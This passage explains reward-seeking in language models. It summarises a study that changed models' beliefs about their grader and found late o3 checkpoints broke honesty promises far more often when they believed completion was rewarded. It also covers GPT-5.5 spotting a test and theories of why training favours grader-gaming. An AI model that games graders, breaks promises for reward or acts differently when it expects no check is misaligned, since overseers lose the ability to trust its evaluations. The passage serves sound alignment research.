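The drawer robot exploits its reward without any notion of a grader. A language model may have such a notion, because its training data includes text about reinforcement learning and it can reason about how a program or a judge will score its answer. Two policies might then give the same correct answer, one because it is correct and the other because the grader will probably accept it. No measure of their answers can distinguish the two policies as long as the grader rewards the answers the designers want.

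Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The team, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, measures it as follows:

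1. They write two sets of artificial documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.
2. They train two copies of the same model, one on each set.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may not believe it or may suspect a test. For example, when a prompt contrasted the grader's preference with the users', GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote code in the style the users preferred.

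In one task, a model has promised its supervisor to be honest and can finish only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. These are the rates of broken promises:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
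| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Someone who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that training had improved its character.

The pattern also appeared in coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Their choices between two authorities that weren't graders changed comparatively little, which helps rule out the possibility that later checkpoints were just more easily influenced by any document. In a separate experiment, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader by 33 points on average, and a version trained to hack its rewards shifted by 86 points.

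These results call for caution because the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Both sets of documents also lowered the rate of broken promises well below its usual level at the early checkpoint, probably because they made honesty more prominent. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a blog post about a small course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Although the project was small, it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

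### Why training might favour reward-seeking

The explanation of the drawer results also applies here, at least loosely. Training makes a behaviour or a way of reasoning more common if the rollouts that contain it score above average. More generally, according to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a pattern of thought spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training selects, though the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was to begin with.

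*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to develop the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking, such as working out what the grader checks, more likely. If a model trains on ten kinds of task, for example, a habit of writing extra tests might raise its score on three of them. Working out what the grader checks could raise its score on all ten, so every part of training would reinforce it. In the toy model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. This may not hold for large language models, because the toy model contains only the forces that its designer put in.

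*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several training set-ups and models. If a developer could identify which pressure was spreading an unwanted trait, they could change that part of the training instead of waiting for the finished model to misbehave.

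### What this means for richer rewards

Rubrics, judges that reason and evaluators that inspect files all produce grades that a policy can learn to anticipate. Suppose an evaluator searches a bug-fixing agent's rollout for signs that it copied the repair from leaked data. An agent that cares about debugging won't copy, and neither will a reward-seeking agent that expects the search. Both get full marks, and as Højmark and colleagues point out, training then cannot penalise the reward-seeking strategy. The two agents may behave differently only later, in a setting where the reward-seeking agent expects no search.

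A better grader is still useful because it reduces the number of cases in which satisfying the grader differs from doing the task. A policy that reliably meets a good grader's criteria is also far more useful than one that exploits a bad grader. But catching a violation and training against it might teach the policy only that this grader checks for it. Højmark and colleagues cite some preliminary support for this concern from an earlier study, in which training against misbehaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

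Varied rubrics, such as Moonshot's for Kimi K2.5, should reduce the reward from narrow tricks, but if the hypothesis about diversity is right, they could also favour a policy that first works out which grader it faces. Højmark and colleagues' results don't settle this, because the experiments changed what models believed about a grader, not how the original reward was built. The same method could be used to test it. A team could train one model on a single outcome score and another on rubrics or an evidence-gathering evaluator, then give both the two sets of documents and see which model changes its behaviour more.
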